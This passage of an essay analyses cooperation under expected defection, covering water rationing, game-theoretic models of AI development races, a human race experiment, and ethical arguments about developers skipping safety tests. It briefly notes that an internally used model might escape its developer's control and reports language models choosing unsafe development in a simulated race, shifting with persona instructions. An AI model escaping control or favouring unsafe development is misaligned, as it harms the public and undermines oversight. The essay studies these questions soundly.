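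An error of this size can reverse someone's best choice. Suppose a woman values the $400 donation as much as $60 for herself. Giving up $30 is then worthwhile if she thinks her partner is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. She should take the $100 if she goes by the expected rate of 47 per cent, but cooperate if she knows the true rate of 69 per cent.

The 69 per cent might have been lower if more money had been at stake. The choice was hypothetical in 11 countries, and the researchers planned to pay only a tenth of the participants in one country chosen at random from the other 114. Giving up $30 therefore reduced a participant's expected earnings by only about 3 cents. However, Andre and colleagues found that countries with higher cooperation rates also had more blood donors and higher vaccination rates. Participants stated their expectations after choosing, so some who had taken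 the $100 may have lowered their estimate of others' cooperation to justify it.

A randomised test gives better evidence that expectations affect behaviour. The researchers told some participants that most of the world's population regards climate change as a serious problem. This led them to expect more cooperation and made them more likely to cooperate themselves. However, the message did not include the true cooperation rate, and it may have persuaded some people that the donation was more valuable. The test supports correcting false pessimism, but it does not show how much of the change came from trust in the other person.

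People who distrust a shared solution may also pay for a private one, such as a household's own tank. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with 7,504 participants in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*. In each group of four, two players received 120 units of money and two received 80. Each player lost any remaining money unless they bought a private solution for 60 units or the group raised 160 for a public one. The group kept 240 units if it funded the public solution, but only 160 if all four players bought private ones.

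Players with more money bought private protection almost twice as often. A simplified version of the game suggests one reason. Suppose each player must choose at the start whether to pay 60 for private protection or an equal share of 40 towards the public solution. A richer player is certain to keep 60 by going private, and keeps 80 by contributing if the others contribute too, so he needs to be 75 per cent confident that they will. A poorer player keeps 20 by going private or 40 if the public solution succeeds, so he needs to be only 50 per cent confident. The people most able to save the shared supply may therefore be the first to abandon it. In the experiment, groups were better at securing the public solution when members contributed early and responded to each other's contributions.

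### Contingent commitments

Many communities have shared scarce water or fish for centuries. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, compared some of them in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and concluded that their members make *contingent commitments*. Each member agrees to follow the rules, except in dire emergencies, as long as the others make the same commitment and keep it. She argued that these commitments last only if monitoring lets members see whether others are complying and rule-breakers face *graduated sanctions*, which start small and increase with the seriousness and repetition of the offence.

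One of her main examples is the irrigated farmland around Valencia in Spain, where rainfall is low and unreliable. In 1435, 84 farmers who drew water from two of the canals met in a monastery to approve formal rules. The rules covered who had a right to water, how farmers would share it in good and bad years, who would maintain the canals, and what fines offenders would pay.

When water is short, farmers along a canal take it in a fixed order. A farmer whose turn arrives opens his gate and takes what his crops need, but he may not waste water, and if he misses his turn he must wait for the next round. Monitoring takes almost no extra effort under this rotation, because the farmer finishing his turn and the farmer waiting for the next one are both at their gates. The first would like to run over and the second would like to start early, but each is there to stop the other. The farmers also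 employ guards to patrol the canals, and they elect the officials who supervise the guards.

On Thursday mornings these officials sit as a water court outside Valencia's cathedral. They hear disputes in public, without lawyers, and decide them quickly. Instead of taking extra water himself, a farmer who suspects his neighbour of doing so can bring a complaint within a week and hear the decision in front of people who know the canal.

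Fines in long-lasting systems of this kind often start low. A fine worth less than an extra hour's water for a drying field can't deter theft by its size alone, but it shows the offender that others are watching, and it shows everyone else that they are not the only ones obeying the rules. A heavy fine for a first offence might embitter a farmer who took water in an emergency and had meant to go on cooperating. Ostrom estimated that recorded thefts in fifteenth-century Castellón, further up the coast, amounted to less than 1 per cent of the opportunities for theft. The true rate must have been higher, since guards miss some thefts, but the farmers kept the system going without eliminating cheating.

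Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players would pay to punish free riders even though they gained nothing material by it, and that they punished more heavily the further a free rider's contribution fell below the group's standard. The students whose contributions declined in the ten-round experiment had no way to punish individuals, so they could respond to a low contribution only by giving less themselves, which also hurt those who had contributed generously.

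The town could borrow from Valencia by reading meters every week, publishing the number of households that complied, and fining the rest a little more each time. Without fines, a report that 95 households complied would reassure a conditional cooperator, but a selfish household would learn from it that it could overdraw safely. Fines are needed to deter the selfish household, and they also give the conditional cooperator a reason to expect that compliance will last.

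### Taking more than the ration

A household may take more than its ration when it needs the water for drinking, cooking, basic hygiene or medical care and cannot get it any other way. A family that runs a dialysis machine at home may need more than the standard amount even if every neighbour complies. Its claim rests on that need, and the ration is at fault for not allowing for it. Hobbes, who was strict about promises, also excused a starving man who takes food in a famine if he cannot buy it or get it through charity. The household should likewise ask the town for an exemption first if there is time.

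Expected defection affects this claim when it threatens a need that the ration would otherwise meet. Suppose 400,000 litres remain, and the household has good evidence that its neighbours will empty the reservoir at the weekend, ten days before emergency supplies arrive. Its four members each need 5 litres a day for drinking and cooking, or 200 litres over the ten days. The household should try to set this aside from its own ration. If it cannot, it may overdraw by the shortfall.

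If all 100 households stored 200 litres, they would take 20,000 litres and leave 380,000. If each filled a 5,000-litre tank, they would need 500,000 litres, and the last 20 tanks would stay empty. Every household can therefore protect a basic need without destroying the supply, but they cannot all fill large tanks. Filling a tank also requires stronger evidence because it is harder to reverse. If the forecast proves wrong, a household that stored 200 litres can drink them and draw less the following week.

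The household may go beyond basic needs only when the ration has collapsed and its restraint would help nobody, since, as the discussion of fair play showed, it need not keep making a useless sacrifice alone. Even then, other people need what is left, and an equal division of the 400,000 litres gives each household 4,000. A household that takes 5,000 because its neighbour did is taking water from someone who has not yet drawn any. If the town is sending saved water by tanker to people with dry wells, restraint still helps someone, so the household may not water its lawn just because its neighbours cheat, even if Murphy is right that it need not save extra to make up for them.

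Water for a livelihood is harder to classify than water for drinking or for a lawn. A farmer whose orchard will die without an extra 2,000 litres may lose twenty years' work, which is far worse than a brown lawn but does not threaten his life. He has good reason to exaggerate the danger, so his neighbours may reasonably doubt him. In Valencia's most severe droughts, the farmers give priority to the crops in greatest danger, and as the drought goes on their officials take more control over how long each farm may draw water. The orchard owner can claim priority under such a rule, but he may not decide the claim himself and open the gate at night.

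## Firms competing in a race

A firm that slows down while its rival speeds up may lose customers to the rival's better product and struggle to win them back, even if no shared resource runs out. This differs from water rationing, where a household that keeps to its ration loses nothing from a neighbour's cheating as long as the reservoir lasts.

Economists have modelled such contests since the patent-race models of the late 1970s and 1980s, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) added the danger that the winning invention causes a disaster. In their model, each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, is also the probability that its AI works as intended. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed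 of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on the patent-race models and on the models of AI competition that followed them.

Suppose two teams would each dislike the other's success as much as a disaster, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.5. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, the chance of a disaster is 25 per cent. It rises to 50 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 52 per cent if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a strong team cuts safety if it sees a close competitor behind it. With five teams instead of two, and no information, the chance of a disaster is 70 per cent.

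Each team in this model chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot slow down and then speed up again if it sees that its rival has not slowed down.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives firms that option. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each sees the other's progress immediately. A firm's capability is the sum of its past development. The *frontier* is the higher of the two firms' capabilities.

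A *safety threshold* also advances, at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. It could represent the state of alignment research or how prepared institutions are. Firms *pace* when they keep the frontier at the threshold by developing at speed g. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) never falls as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the risk immediately, because models already above the threshold stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

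Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so both earn more if they advance equally. The firms discount future profits at a rate r, which is higher for less patient firms.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If they pace together for ever, their profits grow at a rate g(α − β) without any risk. Per unit of current profit, this is worth

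1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they race together for ever, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. The actual hazard can rise as the race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in an *effective hazard*, λ. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing one. Racing together is then worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

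Comparing the two expressions shows that both firms prefer pacing together if λ > (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the net growth each firm loses when both slow from speed 1 to speed g. Each loses (1 − g)α because its own product improves more slowly, and gains back (1 − g)β because its rival's does too.

A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is greater than it would need to be if rivals slowed down too. The main theorem depends on the difference between the firm's losses in these two cases.

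| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Universal racing is an equilibrium. Firms level on the safety threshold never pace for ever in equilibrium. |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Universal racing and the pacing pattern are both equilibria. |
| Above (1 − g)α | The pacing pattern is an equilibrium. Universal racing is not. |

In these equilibria, firms respond only to their current capabilities and the current safety threshold, not to how they got there. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader chooses when to slow down. When firms are level with each other, they pace if they are at the threshold and pause until safety catches up if they are a little above it. If they are too far above it, they race, because they would give up too much growth during a long wait and be exposed to disaster anyway. Two firms that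 are willing to pace this year could therefore be unwilling to stop after a few years of racing.

Trigger strategies do not widen the range of hazards at which firms can pace. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, a threat to race forever after any departure from pacing sustains permanent pacing only when both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. With these profits, that condition gives the same lower cutoff as the theorem.

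### "My rival will race, so I must"

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1, g is 1/2 and r is 3. The cutoffs are therefore 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them and puts the firms in the middle range. One firm is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is behind at 0.10.

Suppose the leader slows to speed 1/2. The rival, at full speed, closes the gap in 0.2 units of time. If the rival will keep racing whatever the leader does, the leader then has to resume racing, having gained a short safe period but lost its lead. Slowing first is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader should race against a rival that always races.

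The same slowdown is worth 0.370 if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up. The next table shows the same calculation for a lower and a higher hazard.

| Effective hazard | Leader races throughout | Leader slows until caught, rival races on | Leader slows until caught, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

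At a hazard of 0.3, a firm that says "my rival will race, so I must" is right to race but gives the wrong reason, because it would prefer to race even if the rival were willing to pace. From level positions, the two firms also prefer racing together, worth 0.435, to pacing together, worth 0.400. This is the deadlock described earlier, in which the firms have no shared interest in a limit. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the firms discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only equilibrium outcome from a tie on the threshold, even if the firms can use threats and promises based on past conduct.

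At 0.9, the statement is true only if the forecast is true, and the forecast can be self-fulfilling. Both firms prefer pacing together, worth 0.400, to racing together, worth 0.345. But if each expects the other to race whatever happens, each has good reason to race, so both forecasts can come true without the race being evidence that either firm wanted it.

A leader in the middle range can slow down without being sure that its rival will pace after catching up, because it can resume racing if the rival doesn't. With these numbers, slowing down is better than racing the whole time if the chance that the rival will pace is at least 17 per cent. The threshold is this low because the leader risks losing only 0.005 and could gain 0.025.

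At a hazard level of 1.2, a leader on the safety threshold does better by slowing down until its rival catches up, even if the rival is certain to go on racing. It earns 0.322 this way and 0.313 by racing from the start, because the safe period is worth more than the lead. A leader that cites its rival's recklessness to justify racing at this hazard level has either miscalculated or thinks the hazard is lower than it is. This result holds only for a firm that is strictly ahead, and only until the rival draws level.

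### Leaders and followers

Only the frontier determines the risk, so a leader that slows down makes both firms safer. A follower that slows down loses profit without reducing the risk, because the leader is already further ahead. If two firms are exactly level and only one slows down, the other still sets the frontier, and the risk stays the same.

A follower's racing is therefore consistent with the pacing pattern. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the follower develops at full speed in both equilibria and behaves differently only after it catches up. A leader that sees a smaller rival developing at full speed learns almost nothing about whether that rival would accept a limit after catching up. It would need other evidence, such as what the rival has agreed to let outsiders inspect. A follower that hopes for restraint later even has a reason to hurry, because a slow follower makes the leader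 wait longer, which makes waiting less attractive.

The size of the lead matters for the same reason. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader with a lead of 0.1 needs a 17 per cent chance that the rival will pace for slowing down to be better than racing for ever. The required chance falls to 7 per cent with a lead of 0.05 and rises to 48 per cent with a lead of 0.2. If the lead is greater than about 0.29, slowing down at once is worse than racing for ever even if the rival is certain to pace after catching up, because catching up would take too long. Closely matched firms can therefore find restraint easier than a dominant firm and a distant challenger. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold does best to pace whatever the size of its lead.

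This conflicts with the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a close second makes the leader less safe. Their leader has one chance to win a decisive prize, so a close rival is only a threat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms keep earning profits alongside each other, and a close rival will soon be able to share the restraint.

Faster progress in safety also favours pacing, because the firms have to sacrifice less growth. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.4, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. If g falls to 0.05, the lower cutoff rises to 0.95, and permanent pacing from a tie is no longer an equilibrium. But Fudenberg and Koh find that a race can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can,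 when the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

### Hidden models and deployment lags

So far each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. Real developers train and use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may see only what a firm could do some months ago. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model by assuming that each firm's capabilities become public and start to produce profit and risk only after a fixed lag L.

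If a firm secretly races while its rival is still pacing, its profits grow faster than they would in an open race. When the rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheat is ahead by (1 − g)L and keeps that lead as long as both firms race at full speed. In the repeated water game, a neighbour who discovered overdrawing could at least stop the household from gaining any further advantage over him, but here the cheat keeps profiting from the lead it gained before discovery until a disaster ends the race.

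Suppose again that the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold. With the other numbers unchanged, secret racing is worth

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L),

and continued pacing is worth 0.400. With no lag, cheating is worth only 0.345. With a lag of 0.25 it is worth 0.377, with 0.5 it is worth 0.395, and with 0.75 it is worth 0.405, so the firms can no longer sustain pacing. The break-even lag is about 0.61. The unit of time is arbitrary, so this is not a number of months, but it shows how a delay in discovery can turn a sustainable limit into an unsustainable one without any change in what the firms want.

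The permissible lag depends strongly on the hazard. When the hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the permissible lag falls from 0.61 to 0.20, because the race that cheating will start is less dangerous to the cheat. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. Once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing at any lag, because even a firm that could race undetected would do better not to. Prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because racing together is an equilibrium at every lag.

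Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a firm can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. The firm gives up its chance to cheat, but its rival no longer has a reason to fear that it is cheating.

This extension assumes that an internal model creates no risk until the firm deploys it, which is doubtful. A model used only internally might still escape the firm's control or help to build something more dangerous. If so, secret racing would be less profitable than calculated, because the firm would bear the risk before it earned the profit. Secret racing would also endanger the rival and the public before either could respond.

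### Trust and transparency

The main model also assumes that each firm understands the other's strategy. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, relax this assumption in a companion model. They begin with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

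In this model a firm that stops developing cannot start again, and the risk ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition can push them no further than the point at which a firm would choose to stop even if its rival's technology stayed where it was. A firm left developing alone at that point would stop at once. Its rival knows this and can safely stop first, so no equilibrium goes past that point.

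That reasoning is weaker when each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, neither firm can count on the other to stop in time in response, and in some equilibria both race until the disaster happens. If the delay is short, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, although each would prefer to stop second.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a type that never stops, like the committed defectors in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race. In one case they study, two ordinary firms would each prefer to stop immediately if the other did. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With an intermediate level of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, the chance that two ordinary firms race for ever becomes very small. When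 trust is lowest, each ordinary firm is therefore right to race given its beliefs, even though both firms are wrong about the other's type.

Greater transparency can do harm, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped risks little by waiting for confirmation before stopping itself. When trust is intermediate, a modest improvement in detection can make waiting so attractive that immediate stopping is no longer an equilibrium, though a larger improvement makes it one again.

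Armstrong and colleagues also found that information could increase the danger, but the teams in their model learned about capability, and did so before making a single irreversible choice. Knowing how close a rival is gives a team a reason to cut corners, whereas a firm that knows a rival has kept to a limit has a reason to keep to it too, if it still has time to respond. An inspection scheme that reported only whether each firm was within an agreed limit would avoid part of the problem Armstrong and colleagues describe, because it need not reveal how close the firms are to each other.

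### What the firms' calculations leave out

The theorem in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* covers only two firms. A leader facing several rivals would have to consider whether all of them would pace once they caught up, since a single rival that refused could restart the race. The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms because each firm that stops can expect the rest to follow in turn, but the argument requires every firm to see every stop immediately.

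The example also assumes that both firms know the hazard. Its cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so if the firms instead had estimates that differed by slightly more than a factor of two, those estimates could fall on opposite sides of the middle range. The more worried firm would think it better to slow down even if its rival was sure to race, and the less worried firm would see no point in a joint limit. Better evidence about the danger could then help more than assurances, because the firms would disagree about the danger rather than each other's honesty. A firm that profits from racing also has a motive to favour the lower estimate.

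The model's most serious omission is the harm a disaster would do to people outside the firms. The firms themselves lose only their future profits. A "low" hazard is low only relative to the profits from growth. If the hazard is a constant 0.3 above the threshold, there is a 26 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time, and a race that never stops will eventually end in disaster. The firms accept this risk because, at a discount rate of 3, a profit one unit of time away is worth only a twentieth of the same profit today.

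Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of the social losses into account. At a constant hazard of 0.3, racing together is worth 0.035 more to each firm than pacing together. If each firm also had to pay damages after a disaster, it would prefer joint pacing once those damages exceeded about 38 per cent of what it initially earns in one unit of time. A liability rule could therefore turn a deadlock into a common interest in restraint, provided the firms could still pay after a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* likewise separates the hazard that falls on others from the effects of discounting and of the contest for position.

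Cooperation between the firms may not help the public either. For some intermediate levels of patience and risk, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safety threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Each tolerates the other's risky turn because its own is coming. An outsider therefore could not infer from the firms' cooperation that they were developing at a safe speed.

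### People in a simulated race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a race of this general kind, and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them to play two companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice.

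Each round was the deadlock described earlier. Unsafe development earned a company more and moved it half a step further than safe development. When the companies chose differently, the unsafe one earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the company that had gone furthest won 100, or the two shared it if they were level.

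The winner, but not the loser, also risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half its rounds under the 60 per cent maximum faced a 30 per cent risk.

The researchers recruited 471 people. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main statistical analysis used 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

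Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to be more careful under a 90 per cent maximum than under a 60 per cent one, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time under both maximums. This is surprising because, under the 90 per cent maximum, a pair that always chose Unsafe could expect to earn only about 7 each, compared with 59 for a pair that always chose Safe.

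The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after people did not behave as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but disappears in the fuller analysis. The three groups also played at different times, and people from South Africa made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, so the maximum risk may not be the only cause of the difference.

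In analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds more than doubled in one version and rose by more than 80 per cent in the fullest versions. In the type of analysis that the researchers had registered, the increase was about a third and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The direction of the effect matches the conditional cooperation that economists find in public goods experiments.

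The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players who trailed by more steps had higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This association is statistically significant when the analysis accounts for the player's first choice (p = 0.048) but not otherwise (p = 0.113). The estimated association is reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Rounds also depend on one another, since choosing Unsafe often tends to put a player ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these associations as the effect of one round's choice on the next.

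Even the stronger finding does not show why people copied their rivals. They might have been retaliating, or they might have expected rivals to repeat their last choice and tried not to fall behind. The experiment did not measure what players expected before each round, so it cannot distinguish a response to an observed defection from an attempt to pre-empt the next one.

In the experiment, a reckless company also endangered only its own earnings, so its rival had no reason to fear that company's setback. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and this shared danger gives a leader a reason to slow down and a follower a reason to do the same. The experiment therefore cannot test their theorem, but it suggests that one company's visible carelessness may make its rival careless too, even when it adds nothing to the danger the rival faces.

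### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the two-player race with language models in place of people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the seven models compared with them ranged from 17 per cent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 per cent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 per cent, but it almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The human players' sequences of moves fell into eleven common patterns, while most of the models kept to a few.

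The researchers also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. A plausible series of moves is therefore weak evidence that a model has reasoned about its rival. Instructions also affected how models played. Among the models tested for this, telling one to play as the most risk-seeking type of executive instead of the most cautious raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played.

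## Competitors' misconduct as a justification

In the simulated race, people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. Business people often defend such copying by saying that everyone is doing it, which they may mean as an excuse or as a justification. In *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, the ethicist Ronald Green (1991) calls an act excusable if it was wrong but others withhold the blame it deserves, for example because the person acted in ignorance. He calls an act justified if the person deserves no blame in the first place.

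Suppose a developer skips its two-month safety tests because its rivals have skipped theirs. If it has only an excuse, it should have run the tests and should run them next time, whereas a justification would permit it to keep skipping them for as long as the justification lasts.

### Five conditions for joining in

Green proposes five conditions for deciding when the prevalence of harmful conduct justifies someone in joining in.

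1. Refraining would unavoidably cause the person a serious loss.
2. Joining in would not do significantly greater harm to others.
3. Joining in would not lead others to do the same.
4. Refraining would not lead others to stop.
5. Refraining would unavoidably lead others to do something even worse.

Someone who meets the first four conditions may join in. If refraining would also make others behave worse, she might have a duty to do so. Green describes the conditions as prima facie, so other considerations can override them.

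For Green, a loss can be unavoidable even if the person has some way to escape it. A firm's loss of sales is unavoidable, for instance, if every way to escape it would put the firm out of business. But Green requires a reasonable and impartial weighing of the alternatives, so a firm cannot dismiss one just because it is inconvenient. He cites Hobbes, who exempted people facing "certain ruin" from moral rules. Green requires only a serious loss, which is easier to show, so the protection his remaining conditions give other people is more important.

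The two conditions about influencing others to join in or to stop cover more than direct imitation. Green also considers the *public rule* implied by an act, meaning what would follow if everyone knew that people in this position were allowed to act this way. Secrecy therefore does not help a developer that skips its tests to meet these conditions. Nobody could copy its example, but if the public rule were that developers may secretly skip their tests whenever rivals do, every developer would have reason to suspect the others.

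The condition about making others behave worse is the easiest to abuse. Green thinks of it as the "Judenrat condition", after the Jewish councils in German-occupied areas during the Holocaust. Council members often argued that they had to cooperate because the Germans would otherwise seize control and cause greater suffering. Green considers the argument valid in form but notes that it usually proved tragically mistaken in fact.

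Green also denies that this condition is enough by itself. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a murderer who offers to spare twenty lives if someone else will kill one person. Refusing leads to more deaths, but Green argues that this doesn't oblige the person to kill, because giving in to such threats would invite others to use people as agents of violence. Similarly, if a careful developer always relaxed its safeguards when rivals threatened to do something worse, its rivals would learn that they could weaken those safeguards by making threats.

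### A demand for a bribe

One of Green's test cases concerns bribery. A customs official demands $20,000 to release goods that a firm has a right to import. All the firm's competitors pay, and refusing would cost it $500,000 in sales. In different versions of the case, the firm ranges from a large multinational to a small partnership.

A multinational with annual sales of $10 billion would lose 0.005 per cent of its sales. That is not a serious loss, so it should refuse to pay the bribe, even if nobody else would ever learn what it did. A large firm's choice may also have more influence, since paying makes bribery look normal and refusing may encourage others to refuse. Green adds that refusing can be prudent, because it may prevent further extortion and protect the firm's standing in its home country.

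In the same situation, a partnership with annual sales of $600,000 would probably go bankrupt if it refused to pay the bribe and lost the sales. If its payment would do little harm and have no influence on anyone else, the partners may pay. Green thinks a loss this serious can sometimes even require someone to take part, if refusing would harm people in the firm or community for whom she is responsible.

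Now suppose the bribe goes to an inspector who will overlook faulty brakes on a shipment of buses. The partners still face bankruptcy, but paying would endanger passengers, so they must refuse. A serious loss is therefore not enough to justify a bribe, however small the firm.

Griffiths and Crisp, who analysed four incidents of attempted bribery, also conclude that a business leader might sometimes be right to pay. On either account, what a bribe would buy matters at least as much as how many competitors are paying.

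### De George's objection

Richard De George (1991) begins his criticism in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* by noting that people do not usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a justification for an otherwise immoral act. Children try it on their parents without success, and business people try it when they pay bribes in countries where everyone else pays. When Abraham pleaded with God to spare Sodom, he asked whether ten just men might be found there. He did not claim that anyone was just because they did what everyone else did.

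The objection can go further. If the partnership is permitted to pay because refusing would ruin it and paying would do little harm, then those two reasons justify the payment by themselves, and the number of other firms paying seems irrelevant.

But the other firms' conduct helps explain why the partners meet the conditions. Refusing to pay is ruinous partly because competitors who pay can get their goods to customers first. One more payment has little influence because officials and importers already expect bribes. "Everyone's doing it" is therefore shorthand for facts that might justify the payment, and anyone who uses it should be able to state those facts.

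In his reply, *Everyone's Doing It* (1991), Green refers to his reading of Kant's first formulation of the categorical imperative as a "legislative" metaphor. Under this formulation, people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. Green's reading matches the emphasis on public rules in his original article. A firm that thinks like a legislator must be willing to let every firm in the same position do what it does, so it cannot defend itself just by pointing to its competitors.

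This answers De George's worry about following the crowd, but it also weakens the partners' case. If everyone knew that small firms facing ruin were allowed to pay bribes, corrupt officials would have a reason to threaten small firms with ruin. Even if the partners' payment had no visible effect on anyone, which is possible, the rule that permits it could encourage extortion.

### A developer drops its tests

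Suppose the developer would lose $40 million by running its tests while its rivals sold untested models. This could be a serious loss for a company with little cash, but the developer should count only the sales it would lose because of the tests. It must also have tried reasonable alternatives, such as raising money or releasing a less capable model that needs less testing.

Suppose also that the tests would prevent an accident causing $30 billion of damage to people outside the company. If skipping them adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of that accident, the expected harm is $30 million, which is less than the developer's loss. If it adds a 1 in 100 chance, the expected harm is $300 million, and the developer must run the tests. But the tests are supposed to show which probability is closer to the truth, so a developer that skips them may not know whether it meets the condition about harm to others.

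The harm to outsiders can exceed everything a company has to lose. In many cases of common misconduct, the people who suffer are competitors. If every firm in a market exaggerates the quality of its products, each firm loses some sales to the others' exaggerations and gains some through its own. People injured by an untested model, however, have gained nothing from the skipped tests unless they also use the model, and the developer's duty not to injure them never depended on its rivals' behaviour.

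The conditions about influence are hard to meet when there are only a few firms and they watch each other closely. One market trader among thousands can overcharge without changing what the others do, but a leading AI developer that drops a safeguard makes the news. Suppose it has four rivals that still run their tests, and its decision makes each of them 20 percentage points more likely to stop. On average, it will cause 0.8 additional defections. If each defection, including its own, carries the same $30 million of expected harm, the total is $54 million, which exceeds the firm's loss.

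Under Anthropic's revised policy, a competitor that releases a potentially dangerous model directly removes one of Anthropic's stated reasons for halting work on a similar one. The competitor therefore cannot claim that its conduct leads nobody else to do the same.

Continued restraint may also influence rivals. If they are conditional cooperators who skipped their tests out of fear, they could have a reason to resume if one developer keeps testing, especially if an outside evaluator confirms that it does. A very small developer that nobody watches can more plausibly claim to have no influence, but it must still show that the harm from its own untested model would not greatly exceed the loss it avoids by skipping the tests.

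A developer may instead argue that keeping its safeguards would make its rivals behave worse, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made when it dropped its pledge to pause. The developer then has to show that its restraint would cause the worse conduct. If a rival would release the same untested model to the same number of customers whatever the developer did, the rival's conduct would be bad, but the developer's restraint would not have made it worse.

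### When the misconduct is only expected

Green's conditions apply to conduct that is already prevalent. Most of them are harder to meet for a developer that claims only that "everyone is about to do it."

If no rival has skipped its safety tests yet, the developer has not lost any sales by running its own. The loss is only predicted, and the developer may be able to avoid it by waiting to see what its rivals do. It can call the loss unavoidable only if responding after a rival skips its tests would be too late, as it might be if one release could win the whole market.

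The comparison of harms also changes when the rivals' misconduct is uncertain. Suppose the developer would lose $40 million by continuing to test if its rivals were certain to skip their tests, and its own untested model would cause $30 million of expected harm. If it thinks the rivals are only 50 per cent likely to skip their tests, its expected loss falls to $20 million, which is less than the harm its model would cause. The developer might also win new customers by skipping its tests before anyone else, but giving up that gain is not a loss that others' misconduct has imposed on it.

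The greatest difference is in how much the choice influences others. Someone who joins a practice that everyone already follows may change very little, whereas the first firm to defect can start the practice and give its rivals a justification for following. It also cannot say that others would continue even if it refrained, because they have not begun, and its restraint may be one reason they have not.

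The case for acting first is therefore strongest if rivals have already made an irreversible decision that has not yet taken effect, such as by signing contracts to deliver untested models next week. Their misconduct would be nearly certain, and the developer's choice would no longer influence it. Even then, the developer would have to consider the harm its own model might do.

### Training and doping

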